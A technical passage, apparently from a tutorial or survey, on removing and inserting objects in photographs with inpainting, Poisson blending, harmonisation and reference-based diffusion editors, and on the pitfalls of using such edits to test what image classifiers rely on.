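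On street photographs, the car remover had an FID of 42.6 against photographs without cars, compared with 48.2 for the standard LaMa, which has the same structure. Oh and Kim also report that ordinary further training on pictures full of cars or people made inpainters worse at removal in five of ten cases. The five cases fit their explanation, but the evidence overall is mixed. The class-specific removers also leave shadows.

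Similar objects nearby, such as the other bottles in a row, can also cause the inpainter to paint another one where the object was removed. *DORS* (2026) describes a system that limits how much the fill draws on these neighbours but still uses the rest of the background.

### Learning from photographs taken before and after

The most direct way to train a model to remove objects is to show it real photographs of the same scene with and without an object. For ObjectDrop, professional photographers put a camera on a tripod, photographed a scene, took one object away and photographed the scene again. Winter and colleagues collected 2,500 such pairs and trained a diffusion inpainter to produce the second photograph from the first and a mask of the object. The object's shadow is also missing from the second photograph, so the model learns to remove the shadow even though it lies outside the mask.

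They also keep the object's pixels in the model's input, whereas most inpainters blank them out. Keeping them helps when the object is partly transparent or the mask is imperfect.

Without the extra training, the same inpainter replaced the object with a similar one and left its shadow. Results began to look good with about 1,000 training pairs, and the finished system, ObjectDrop, could also remove buildings, although none of the pairs showed a building being removed. When 50 people compared it with two programs that edit images from typed instructions, they preferred ObjectDrop in 64% of choices against Emu Edit and 87% against MGIE.

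Other teams have looked for easier ways to collect such pairs. Frames from a fixed video camera can show a street with and without a passing car, but this works only for things that move, and the light or other objects may change between frames. Zhao and colleagues photographed 2,878 pairs for their system, ObjectClear, and kept 163 of them for a test set called OBER-Test. They made 10,000 more training examples by cutting out the objects with their shadows and pasting them onto flat ground in other photographs.

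Zhou and colleagues filtered existing collections of edited pictures for pairs in which the change was confined to one area and matched the named object. This gave them 280,000 pairs, far more than anyone has photographed, but an editing program produced the "before" or "after" picture in each pair, so that picture may contain the program's mistakes.

### How current removal systems compare

Before-and-after pairs also make it possible to score a removal against a real photograph of the empty scene. The usual score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels:

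PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / typical pixel error)

The typical error is the root mean square difference on the 0–255 brightness scale. An error of 25.5 gives 20 dB and an error of 2.55 gives 40 dB, so a higher decibel value means a smaller error. In *TurboClear*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems this way, including their own. The table shows six of them.

| System | OBER-Test, whole picture | OBER-Test, inside object mask | RORD-Val, whole picture | RORD-Val, inside object mask |
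|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL inpainting (general) | 22.4 | 12.3 | 20.2 | 12.3 |
| Attentive Eraser | 27.2 | 20.9 | 24.1 | 17.8 |
| OmniPaint | 29.1 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 17.6 |
| ObjectClear | 32.1 | 23.3 | 27.4 | 19.4 |
| FlashClear | 32.5 | 23.6 | 27.6 | 20.0 |
| TurboClear | 34.9 | 24.4 | 28.3 | 19.9 |

The gap between the general inpainter and the dedicated systems is large on both test sets. The ranking of the best systems is less certain. TurboClear started as a copy of ObjectClear and learned from OBER's training pictures, so it has an advantage on OBER-Test. Its lead is smaller on RORD-Val. TurboClear has a higher PSNR than ObjectClear on both sets, but the 20 participants in a blind trial rated its results worse in 31% of comparisons.

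Zhou and colleagues' system also had an advantage on their own test set, where it beat ObjectClear by almost 3 dB. On RORD-Val, it scored slightly lower than ObjectClear (25.6 against 25.8 dB) but did better on a separate measure of whether the fill contains invented objects. On that measure, where lower is better, it scored 0.25, ObjectClear 0.32 and FLUX Fill 0.54.

PSNR can't serve as a removal success rate. A good fill gets a lower score if its wood grain differs from the real desk's, and a faint ghost of the mug may barely lower the score. *VibeEdit* (2026) uses checks that are closer to what a tester needs. It has a vision-language model compare the two pictures and answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the object is gone, whether the fill looks natural, and whether any outline, fragment or shadow remains.

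Speed matters for large tests. On one graphics processor, Guo and colleagues measured about 20 seconds per picture for OmniPaint, 2.3 for ObjectClear and 0.04 for TurboClear. At those speeds, 10,000 pictures would take more than two days, about six hours and about seven minutes, respectively.

### Shadows, reflections and leashes

Dedicated systems differ most in how they handle the area outside the object. *RevealLayer* (2026) compared results on OBER-Test by eye and found that PowerPaint, SmartEraser, RORem and Attentive Eraser left even small shadows and often added stray objects. ObjectClear did reasonably well in most scenes but generated unwanted content when the object had covered a large area. *RevealLayer* presents a competing system, so its choice of examples may not be neutral. But *DORS* reports that its own system can also remove an object cleanly and still leave its shadow or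 reflection.

One way to handle incomplete masks is to have the network predict how far the edit should extend. Zhou and colleagues replace the fixed mask m in the blending formula with a predicted map of values between 0 and 1. On RORD-Val, with masks that covered only the object, this second stage of training raised PSNR from 22.0 to 23.8 dB.

A tester can also remove the shadow separately. *FreeDeshadow* (2026) describes a system that deletes only the shadow of a chosen object and keeps the object and all other shadows. This could produce a useful comparison picture that shows the mug without its shadow.

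Removing an object can also make things connected to it look out of place. *Interaction-Consistent Object Removal via MLLM-Based Reasoning* (2026) includes pictures of a dog on a leash and of a watering can pouring water. If only the dog is removed, the leash will hang in the air. Removing the leash too makes the picture plausible, but then two objects have changed instead of one. The tester has to accept one of these problems or avoid such pictures.

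### Editors that follow an instruction

Instruction-following editors need no mask. Developers train many of them on examples that each contain an original image, an instruction and the edited result. Other editors work backwards from the photograph to the noise that would have produced it, then generate the picture again from that noise with a changed description.

*An Extensive Benchmark for Single-round and Multi-round Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) found that removing objects was among the most difficult tasks for the instruction-based image editing models it tested, along with edits that involve counting.

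Generative editors also change pixels outside the edited region. In *Interaction-Consistent Object Removal via MLLM-Based Reasoning*, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 altered a floor and a wall while removing a person, and took off someone's hat while removing a dog. Google's Nano Banana left one person's reflection in a window. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows an editor that beautified a person and moved an elephant, though the instructions asked for neither.

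Most of the unwanted change is harder to see. *SR-Edit* (2026) examined edits for which people had marked the region that should change. On average, pixels inside that region changed only 2.32 times as much as pixels outside it. Excluding changes below a threshold raised the ratio to 7.71, so much of the change outside the region was weak and scattered.

Among the newer editors tested in *SatEdit* (2026), Nano Banana 2 changed the surroundings less than GPT Image 2 or Qwen-Image-Edit did. The comparison used only 20 pictures, too few to treat any of these editors as safe for a test.

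### Why the rest of the picture changes, and how to restore it

Even with a mask, an edit can change areas that should stay fixed. *FlashEdit* (2025) points to attention, the mechanism by which these networks relate every part of a picture to every other part, which can let the edit affect areas outside the mask. Compression also contributes, because passing a photograph through the encoder and decoder loses fine detail everywhere, even if the blending step protected the compressed values outside the mask.

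*PixelDiT* (2025) compared a diffusion model that works directly on pixels with FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, which use compression. Across 281 edits, the pixel model's squared error outside the edited area was about a sixth of FLUX's and a third of Stable Diffusion 3's. The models also differ in other ways, so compression may not account for the whole gap.

The best remedy is to put the original pixels back. ObjectClear and TurboClear both do this by blending the generated picture with the original photograph, using a soft map of the object and its effects. Guo and colleagues found that blending raised their system's score outside the object mask from 29.2 dB, a typical error of about 9 brightness levels, to 38.9 dB, or about 3 levels. ObjectClear scored 35.5 dB and OmniPaint 30.0 dB. These scores compare each result with a real photograph of the scene without the object, so a leftover shadow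 counts as an error along with any unwanted change.

If an editor keeps the picture's size and alignment, a tester can do the same by applying the masking formula again to its output. The mask has to cover the object's shadow and reflection as well as the object, or this last step will paste the shadow and reflection back in.

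## How an object is put into a photograph

An editor can insert an object by pasting its pixels from another photograph or by having a generative model draw it in place. Pasting keeps the object as the camera recorded it, so it needs several corrections to fit its new surroundings. *Making Images Real Again* gives a sensible order for them: choosing the place and size, blending the border, matching the colour and light, and adding a shadow. A generative model does most of this in one step, but the object it draws may differ from the one the tester wanted.

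### Choosing the object and cutting it out

A tester who wants to insert a mug can usually choose among many photographs of mugs. One with a similar camera angle and lighting to the target picture will need less correction. Programs for "foreground object search" automate this choice. One network turns the target picture into a list of numbers, another does the same for each candidate object, and the program ranks the candidates by how close their lists are to the picture's. A network that takes finished composites as input is much more accurate, but it is slow because every candidate needs its own composite.

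The next step is to cut the object out. Segmentation programs label each pixel as object or background, which works for a mug but not for fur or hair, where a single pixel can contain both. Matting programs instead give each pixel a value between 0 and 1, which the masking formula handles in the same way as a feathered edge.

### Choosing the place and size

The right size for an inserted object depends on its depth in the scene. With the same lens, a mug that is 120 pixels tall at one metre should be 60 pixels tall at two metres. Some early placement programs found a surface that could support the object and set its size from the depth there. Others kept the size fixed and moved the object only sideways, assuming that points at the same height in a picture are at similar depths.

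Newer programs learn placement from labelled composites such as those in the OPA dataset. The SimOPA network scores one finished composite at a time, so comparing 1,000 positions takes 1,000 runs. Its successor, FOPA, receives the background and the object at a chosen size and scores every position in a single run.

In the survey *Making Images Real Again*, two networks that score possible positions, SimOPA and FOPA, usually found better positions for an object than two networks that propose one position directly. The evidence is a set of example pictures, and the survey shares authors with both SimOPA and FOPA. The two scoring networks still made mistakes with occlusion, for example when placing a fire hydrant among fallen branches.

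### Blending the border

Feathering the mask softens a seam but doesn't change the object's brightness or colour. *Poisson Image Editing* (Pérez, Gangnet and Blake, 2003) introduced a method that removes the seam by adjusting the whole pasted region. It relies on people noticing abrupt changes in brightness much more easily than slow ones. The program copies the differences between neighbouring pixels of the object, called gradients, and makes the border match the target picture exactly.

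Let g be the source picture, f\* the target picture, Ω the region to fill and ∂Ω its border. The program looks for new brightness values f that minimise

∫∫ |∇f − ∇g|² over Ω, with f = f\* on ∂Ω

where ∇ is the gradient. The solution satisfies a Poisson equation:

Δf = Δg inside Ω, with f = f\* on ∂Ω

The symbol Δ, the Laplacian, measures how a pixel differs from the average of its neighbours. For a single row of pixels, numbered by i, the equation becomes

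2fᵢ − fᵢ₋₁ − fᵢ₊₁ = 2gᵢ − gᵢ₋₁ − gᵢ₊₁

Suppose the source row shows a dark object on a grey table, and the target row shows a paler table that gets brighter from left to right. Pixels 0 and 5 are the border, and the program has to calculate the values of the four pixels between them.

| | Pixel 0 (border) | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 (border) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 100 | 90 | 40 | 50 | 90 | 100 |
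| Plain paste | 160 | 90 | 40 | 50 | 90 | 190 |
| Poisson blend | 160 | 156 | 112 | 128 | 174 | 190 |
| Blend minus source | 60 | 66 | 72 | 78 | 84 | 90 |

The plain paste has jumps of 70 and 100 at its two ends. To remove them, the program starts from the five steps between pixels in the source, which are −10, −50, +10, +40 and +10. These add up to 0, but the target rises by 30 from one border to the other. The squared error is smallest when the missing 30 is divided equally among the steps, so the program adds 6 to each. The new steps are −4, −44, +16, +46 and +16, which lead from 160 to 190.

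The seam is gone, but the object's two darkest pixels have changed from 40 and 50 to 112 and 128. The program has added the brightness mismatch at the border to the object itself, in amounts that vary smoothly from one side to the other (last row of the table).

In a colour picture, the program solves the equation separately for red, green and blue, so a colour difference between the old and new backgrounds tints the object. For example, suppose someone copies a white mug (230, 230, 230), with a rim of the pale desk around it (220, 220, 220), onto a red tablecloth (200, 40, 40). The tablecloth differs from the desk by (−20, −180, −180) all along the border, so the program adds that difference to every pixel inside, and the white mug becomes red (210, 50, 50).

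Colour also bleeds into the selected region from anything in the target picture that touches its edge. Pérez and colleagues reduce this by using the stronger of the source and target gradients at each point. This variant also works for objects with holes and for partly transparent ones, such as a rainbow. However, the grain of the table may have stronger gradients than a smooth mug and show through it.

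*Making Images Real Again* recommends Poisson blending only when the colours at the object's edge should be close to those of the background beside it. Networks trained for blending avoid some of the tinting that Poisson blending causes, but they have other faults. For example, one that often gave good results erased the small leaves of a pineapple and failed on a plastic bag. A tester should compare the object before and after blending, because the classifier may rely on the lost colour or detail to recognise it.

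### Matching colour and light

Harmonisation networks recolour a pasted object to suit the scene. Training one requires pairs of mismatched and correct pictures. Researchers often make a pair by shifting the colours of one object in an ordinary photograph towards those of a similar object in another photograph. They then train the network to restore the original.

Many of these networks predict a colour rule instead of new pixels. A simple rule might multiply the object's red values by 0.9 and its blue values by 1.2, which turns (200, 150, 100) into (180, 150, 120). Applying one rule to the whole object keeps its lettering and texture, and is fast even on large photographs.

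An orange mug and a white mug under a warm lamp can look the same in a photograph. They need different corrections, so the network may change the mug's true colour when correcting it. Applying a single rule to the whole mug also can't move a highlight from the left side to the right. That requires a relighting program that changes the shading from place to place.

Earlier recolouring methods made a composite worse when it already looked real. BargainNet, a network that recolours the inserted object, also estimates how badly the object clashes with the scene, so the tester can recolour only the objects that need it.

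### Adding shadows and dealing with occlusion

SGRNet, an early network for adding shadows to real photographs, works in two stages. It first compares features of the object with features of the background to predict a shadow mask, s, with values from 0 to 1. It then predicts how dark the shadow should be and makes a darkened copy of the picture. The two pictures are combined with a version of the masking formula:

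result = (1 − s) × original + s × darkened copy

If the desk has a brightness of 180 in the original and 90 in the darkened copy, a pixel at the soft edge of the shadow with s = 0.5 has a brightness of 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 90 = 135.

Training such a network requires pictures with and without an object's shadow. For the DESOBA dataset, researchers made 839 training pictures by removing shadows from real photographs by hand. Some of the shadows SGRNet generated matched the original shadows perfectly, so it seems to have learned from traces of the retouching. It therefore probably does worse on new composites than on DESOBA's test pictures. A later version of the dataset has 21,575 pictures, made by removing shadows with an inpainting program.

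Diffusion models now produce the most convincing shadows, but *Making Images Real Again* finds that they often fail in complex scenes or lighting. Even in simpler scenes, the shadow's outline may not match the object's details. Researchers train networks to add reflections in much the same way. Some also give the network the cut-out object as a guide, because a reflection is usually close to a mirror image of the object.

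To put a cat behind a fence, a program estimates the distance to each part of the scene and deletes the parts of the cat that nearer things should hide. If the fence is three metres away and the cat belongs at four, the program sets the cat's mask to 0 wherever there is a fence post, so the post stays visible. Most placement programs avoid this by choosing positions where nothing should cover the object.

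### Generating an object from a text prompt

Diffusion inpainting can insert an object as well as remove one. The editor masks an area and describes the new object in words. Yang and colleagues made their random replacements in COCO photographs this way, using the new object's category name as the prompt. They masked the old object with a rectangle slightly larger than its outline to leave fewer traces of it.

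Because small objects often came out badly, Yang and colleagues cropped the photograph around the mask, generated the object at a larger scale, shrank the result and blended it back into the full picture.

The object detector used to check the pictures was chosen by comparing several on 1,000 pictures that people had labelled. When it reported the new object, it was right 94% of the time, but it missed about a third of the successful insertions. Another detector was right 96% of the time but missed 61% of them.

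Screening with a detector makes a test set more reliable, but it favours objects that are easy to recognise. If a tester then uses the set to measure how often other detectors miss inserted objects, the result will probably be too low.

Prompts also give little control over the object's appearance. The word "mug" fits any mug, and each run may produce a different one. A tester who wants the same mug in a hundred scenes has to give the model a picture of it.

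### Generating an object from a reference photograph

The obvious way to train a model on reference photographs is to cut an object out of a picture, hide the place it came from, and reward the model for restoring the picture from the cut-out. *Paint by Example* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) found that a model trained this way learns to copy the cut-out into the gap. Copying works during training, when the cut-out fits perfectly, but the result looks very unnatural when the object comes from another photograph.

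The researchers discouraged exact copying by limiting what the model receives. A network called CLIP, trained to match pictures with captions, reduces the reference photograph from about 150,000 numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colours) to 1,024. The diffusion model receives these numbers at each step through cross-attention, a mechanism that lets every part of the new picture use them. They describe the object roughly, without fine detail, so the model has to draw it afresh. During training, the researchers also flipped, rotated, blurred and distorted the reference so that exact copying would not work.

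The user can control how closely the result follows the reference. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the reference and one without it, and combines them:

prediction = without + s × (with − without)

If the model predicts 0.3 for a value with the reference and 0.2 without it, setting s to 5 gives 0.2 + 5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.7. This exaggerates the reference's influence, but it can't bring back details that CLIP left out.

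*AnyDoor* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives the model much more information. It replaces CLIP with DINOv2, a network trained on pictures without captions, which is better at telling similar objects apart. DINOv2 supplies 257 lists of numbers, one for the whole object and 256 for its parts. A second input carries fine detail. The program finds the object's sharp edges, keeps the original colours along them, and places this sketch at the chosen spot in the scene. The sketch can show the logo on a backpack while still letting the model change the backpack's lighting and position.

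The researchers had first tried placing the complete cut-out there. The results were more faithful, but they looked too much like the reference photograph.

The system was also trained on video, with an object from one frame as the reference and another frame as the correct answer, so the training examples showed the same object from different angles and in different poses. Because video frames are often blurred, training used video more in the early denoising steps, which settle the overall shape and pose, and still photographs more in the later steps, which settle the texture.

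Fifteen people rated the results on a scale from 1 to 4. *AnyDoor* scored 3.06 for keeping the object's identity, compared with 2.10 for *Paint by Example*. *AnyDoor* scored slightly lower for variety among four versions of the same insertion (2.88 compared with 3.04).

### The trade-off between fit and identity

Wang and Niu (2026), in *OSInsert*, describe this trade-off in current systems. *Paint by Example* and a similar system, ObjectStitch, can turn an object to suit the scene but lose its details, especially if the object is rare or has a complex pattern. *AnyDoor* and Insert Anything keep the details but have trouble changing the viewpoint. Insert Anything gives its model the reference photograph and the background side by side, so the model can use every detail of the reference. But if the reference shows a car from the front and the street scene needs a side view, the model may copy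 the front view into the street.

Wang and Niu combine the two kinds of system. ObjectStitch first draws the object in a suitable pose, a segmentation program traces its outline, and Insert Anything fills the outline with details from the reference. They give example pictures as evidence but no measurements. If ObjectStitch drew a mug with a misshapen handle, Insert Anything would fill in the same misshapen outline.

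Other systems from 2026 try to control the pose or strengthen the reference. As a simple alternative to its own method, *Direct 3D-Aware Object Insertion via Decomposed Visual Proxies* (2026) tested building a three-dimensional model of the object from the reference and inserting it at the desired angle. This alternative got the pose right but lost much of the object's fine detail. *InsertFuse* (2026) reports that reference details can also weaken while a diffusion model adapts the object to the scene, and it amplifies the reference's influence with a formula like the one above.

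Wang and Niu found that two commercial editors, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 5.0, gave inserted objects plausible poses and preserved their details, but often put them slightly outside the requested rectangle or made them the wrong size. The editors also slightly changed the colour and brightness of the background.

Researchers often measure how well an inserted object keeps its identity by passing it and the reference through CLIP or DINO and comparing the lists of numbers the network produces. If the network doesn't pick up small lettering, the score can be high even for a bottle whose label has turned to gibberish. A system that describes the object with a network related to DINO, as *AnyDoor* does with the later version DINOv2, may also have an advantage on the DINO score.

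### Starting from the pasted pixels

A recent alternative is to paste the object first and have a generative model correct the result. *A Bridge from Paste to Place* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called Paste2Place. Most diffusion models start from random noise and have to rebuild the whole object, but Paste2Place starts from a compressed version of the pasted picture and predicts only the changes the picture needs. This takes one step and about 0.7 seconds.

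To separate the object's own colour from the light falling on it, the system uses a simple model of brightness:

brightness = A × S + R

The brightness of a surface is A × S + R, where A is the surface colour, S is the shading, and R covers everything else, such as reflections and glow. On a scale from 0 to 1, a matt mug with A = 0.8, S = 0.5 and R = 0 has a brightness of 0.4. In a dimmer scene with S = 0.25, its brightness should be 0.2. The mug gets darker, but its surface colour stays at 0.8. The system predicts similar changes for the surroundings, including the mug's shadow on the desk.

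Li and colleagues trained it on about 77,000 computer-rendered pairs and 9,000 pairs made from photographs taken with and without an object. They compared it with 11 other systems on 1,250 pictures for which they had the correct result. The table shows six of the 12 systems, including MV-CoLight, which also corrects light and shadow. Better results have a higher PSNR and lower values for the two errors.

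| System | PSNR, whole picture (dB) | Squared error inside the object | Error where the surroundings should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paste2Place | 30.8 | 713 | 0.059 |
| MV-CoLight | 24.4 | 3,091 | 0.134 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.0 | 4,042 | 0.137 |
| Insert Anything | 21.8 | 6,027 | 0.172 |
| OmniPaint | 21.7 | 5,745 | 0.134 |
| AnyDoor | 20.4 | 6,594 | 0.168 |

These figures exaggerate Paste2Place's lead. The correct pictures keep the pasted object's exact pose, so a system that turns the object scores badly even if the result looks natural. The researchers also built the test set the same way as their training data. When 15 volunteers rated 250 other composites on a scale from 1 to 5, the gap was much smaller, with Paste2Place averaging 4.01, Qwen-Image 3.60 and Nano Banana Pro 3.58.

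A comparison of models trained on the same data gives better evidence for starting from the pasted pixels. When Li and colleagues trained FLUX.2, a general image generator, on their pairs, its squared error inside the object was 1,649. Paste2Place had an error of 842 without its model of light and colour and 713 with it, so most of the improvement came from correcting the pasted picture instead of generating a new one.

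The method can't show the object from an angle that isn't in the source photograph, so it can't correct mismatched perspective, such as when a car photographed from above is put into a street scene. The tester then needs a photograph from a better angle, or a generated car that may differ from the original.

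## When a changed prediction can be attributed to the object

Even when an edit looks flawless, a changed prediction can be attributed to the object only if four conditions hold: the edit changed only the object, the model should be able to handle the edited picture, the tester knows the right answer for that picture, and that answer doesn't justify the model's response. Any one of these can fail while the other three hold.

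### Two meanings of "without the object"

"The same picture without the mug" can mean two things. One is the photograph the camera would have taken if the mug had not been on the desk. It doesn't have the mug's shadow or reflection, and it shows the part of the desk the mug was hiding. The other is the existing photograph with only the mug's pixels replaced, so the shadow is still on the desk.

The photograph of the empty desk shows how the model would behave if the mug weren't there, while the picture with the leftover shadow shows how much the model relies on the mug's own appearance when everything else stays available. Suppose a multi-label classifier's "mug" score is 0.90 on the original, 0.40 with the mug's pixels replaced, and 0.10 with the shadow removed as well (these numbers are invented). A tester who stopped at 0.40 might report that the model detects mugs on empty desks. But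 0.30 of that score came from the shadow, and the model hardly detects a mug when the desk is really empty.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, point out that physically removing an object from a scene without changing anything else is impractical in most applications. Photographers have done it for a few thousand before-and-after pairs. For any other photograph, the tester has to invent what was behind the object, so the model may be reacting to this new content rather than to the object's absence.

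Tian, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?*, avoided inpainting partly for this reason. They filled each object's region with plain black, grey and white in turn and used the majority result. Their removal test flags a picture if the classifier's label stays the same and its confidence does not fall after the fill. To see whether the choice of colours mattered, they repeated the test on one classifier with 15 colours. The test flagged 232 pictures with three colours and 221 with 15, but only 169 pictures were flagged both times.

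Tian and colleagues conclude that three colours are enough. That seems fair for the total, but more than a quarter of the individual cases depended on the choice of colours. Also, all 15 fills were flat patches, so the comparison can't reveal a bias common to all flat patches.

The best way to address doubts about whether the object caused a changed prediction is to fill the gap it leaves in several quite different ways, and attribute to the object only the change that all of them produce. If a mug is removed from a photograph of a desk, for example, comparing the fills shows whether the conclusion depends on a guess about the desk behind it, though it can't recover what was really there.

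### What a filled region does to the model

An unnatural fill can by itself change a model's prediction. In one example from Agarwal and Nguyen, a classifier gave the label "freight car" a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered this to 0.391. Greying out irregular areas of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. Anyone who attributed both drops to the covered content, rather than to the grey fill, would conclude that the background mattered more than the car.

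In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues measured the problem by blacking out 16 × 16 pixel squares in ImageNet pictures. With half of each picture blacked out, the widely used convolutional network ResNet-50 gave a few unrelated labels far too often, among them "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant squares first. Once a quarter of the picture was missing, most of its new predictions were largely unrelated to what remained.

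Jain and colleagues reached similar conclusions whether they blacked out scattered squares, which look like a crossword, or irregular regions that follow the edges in the picture. A single object-shaped patch may therefore be no safer than scattered squares.

One way around the bias is to use a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that cuts the picture into squares and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. The tester can drop the tokens of the unwanted region, so nothing has to fill the gap. In tests, one such transformer mostly kept its original answer even when large parts of the picture were missing. This method requires access to the model's inner workings, and it removes whole squares, so removing a mug also removes some of the desk around it.

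The other remedy is to retrain the network on pictures with random squares blacked out. This greatly reduced the bias in ResNet-50, but the retrained network is no longer the one the tester set out to examine.

Inpainting works with any model. Agarwal and Nguyen compared it with simpler fillers. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs of birds, used a program to outline each bird, and filled the outlined area in four ways. The table shows how often the Inception-v3 classifier still gave the right label.

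| What filled the bird's outline | Pictures still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original photograph) | 92.3% |
| A blurred version of the bird | 26.4% |
| Flat grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Inpainting removed more of the evidence for the bird than blur or grey did, because both of those leave the bird's shape visible. Yet 8.9% is far above the 0.1% expected by chance with 1,000 labels. The mask may have missed a few feathers, the inpainter may have painted new ones, or the classifier may have inferred the bird from its surroundings.

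A later study suggests that surroundings can account for a result of this size. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed the labelled object from 1,137 ImageNet photographs. Automatic inpainting often left parts of the object, repeated textures or produced impossible structures, so a person chose the region, repeated the inpainting where necessary and rejected poor results. Six classifiers still gave the missing object's label 13.3% of the time on average. When they gave a different label, it was among the 25 classes most similar to the missing object's about a quarter of the time.

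Neither a score above chance nor a very low score therefore proves whether a removal worked. Random noise produced the lowest score in the bird test, but it hides no more of the bird than flat grey does, so the noise itself probably caused the extra errors.

Insertions have a similar problem at their borders. In *Cut, Paste and Learn*, Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) trained detectors to find particular groceries, such as one brand of rice, using pictures of rooms with photographs of the groceries pasted in. Plain pasting leaves a subtle edge around each object, and the detectors relied on that edge instead of the packaging. They did worse in real kitchens because objects there have no such edges.

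To keep the detector from using the edge as a clue, the researchers produced several versions of the same scene, with every object in the same place, changing only how they blended the border. Because the right answer stayed the same while the border varied, the detector had to learn from the object. Its score on real kitchen photographs rose from 65.9 with plain pasting to 73.7, on a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms.

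Good blending alone doesn't explain the result. Poisson blending, which removes the seam but can tint the object, scored only 58.4 on its own. *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023) reports a similar experiment with a stricter measure. Plain pasting scored 16.5, three kinds of blur scored between 17.7 and 17.9, and a mixture of all four methods scored 19.4.

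The borders of a pasted object may not affect a classifier trained on ordinary photographs, but a tester can check by making each insertion with several kinds of blending and seeing whether the model's response stays the same.

### When the right answer is uncertain

Removing an object doesn't always make its label wrong. In the test by Tian and colleagues, three classifiers broke the removal rule 1,392 times. Two graduate students checked 654 of these cases by hand and confirmed only 419 as violations.

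Of the other 235 pictures, 181 contained another object of the same kind. A photograph labelled "confectionery", for example, showed many sweets, but the dataset marked only one area of them, so "confectionery" was still correct after the edit. In 32 pictures, the edit had removed only part of the object. One of these showed a drilling platform whose upper half lay outside the marked rectangle. Four pictures had both faults, and the rest were unclear or wrong for other reasons. Without the hand check, the number of failures in the sample would have been more than 50% higher.

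Better annotation helps. When the researchers used COCO photographs, which come with an outline for each object, 78% of the flagged cases were confirmed, compared with 64% before. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, have since relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, aiming to draw a rectangle around every object that a person notices at first glance. They leave out tiny objects that people recognise only after zooming in, but a classifier may use these, so a tester still has to look for them.

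Single-label classifiers raise another difficulty, because many ImageNet pictures have several correct labels and, as Volkov and colleagues found, about 12% of the official labels are wrong. One photograph they relabelled, officially a "computer mouse", also shows a keyboard, a space bar, a desk, a mobile phone, a hooded sweatshirt, a T-shirt and a window shade, all of which are ImageNet classes. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) includes another "computer mouse" photograph that shows objects from at least 11 other classes.

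Even if a classifier should name the main object, a switch from "mouse" to "keyboard" isn't necessarily a mistake. The official label usually comes from the search query that found the picture, as Volkov and colleagues explain, and people don't always agree on which object is the main one. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) notes that many pictures contain several equally prominent objects. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that, for some classes, the object people considered the main one frequently differed from the official label.

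The probabilities can mislead even when the top label doesn't change. A single-label classifier first gives each label a positive raw score and then divides it by the total, so that the results add up to one. In this invented example, removing the mouse lowers only the raw score for "mouse":

| Label | Raw score before | Probability before | Raw score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
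| Mouse | 6 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Keyboard | 3 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Everything else | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.20 |

The probability of "keyboard" doubles, although the edit added no evidence for a keyboard. Comparing raw scores avoids this problem, as does using a multi-label classifier. A tester who sees only probabilities can choose two labels that the edit shouldn't affect and compare their ratio before and after the edit. Here "keyboard" is three times as probable as "everything else" both times, which correctly suggests that the evidence for a keyboard didn't change.

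Inserting an object can alter it so much that its original label no longer applies. Tian and colleagues covered everything in a picture outside the rectangle marking a car wheel, but the rectangle included only the centre of the wheel. ImageNet defines a car wheel as having a tyre, so it was reasonable for a classifier not to predict that label. Generated objects may also fail to fit their labels.

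Sometimes an edit leaves the object intact but removes the information needed to name it. One snake in ImageNet was labeled "Saharan horned viper" but was actually a sidewinder, a North American species that looks nearly identical to non-experts. Volkov and colleagues established this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. If someone cut out that snake and put it on a plain background, even a careful person might be unable to tell which of the two species it was.

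A tester can check the inserted object for damage by showing it to people by itself and asking what it is. The tester can also give the model the same cut-out on a plain background to see whether the model recognises it. Bersch and colleagues did this with black, white and noisy backgrounds, and accuracy was about 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. If a model fails on the plain cut-out, its failure in a new scene is weak evidence about the scene's effect.

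### When the response counts as a mistake

Even with a clean edit and a known answer, the tester has to decide how large a change matters. A flipped label is weak evidence if the classifier originally scored "mouse" at 0.41 and "keyboard" at 0.40, since almost any edit could reverse their order.

Tian and colleagues measure certainty as the gap between the two highest probabilities. Suppose a classifier assigns 0.80 to "mouse" and 0.10 to "keyboard", and these change to 0.55 and 0.25 when the mouse is removed. Its certainty has fallen from 0.70 to 0.30, so it passes their removal test, even though it still labels the photograph "mouse". The test therefore misses many failures. A stricter rule would count them, but it would also count some harmless cases. It is best to choose the rule before seeing the results and to report the size of each change as well as the number of failures.

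The opposite edit shows that a confirmed failure can still have more than one explanation. Tian and colleagues kept the target object and covered everything else with a flat colour, which changed the predicted label 15,198 times across the same three classifiers. The students checked a sample of these failures and confirmed that the object was still there in 96% of them. This establishes the correct label, but not that the classifiers needed the missing surroundings. All three were convolutional networks, and Jain and colleagues found that blanked-out areas can change such a network's answer by themselves. A further comparison is needed to separate the two explanations.

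### Control edits

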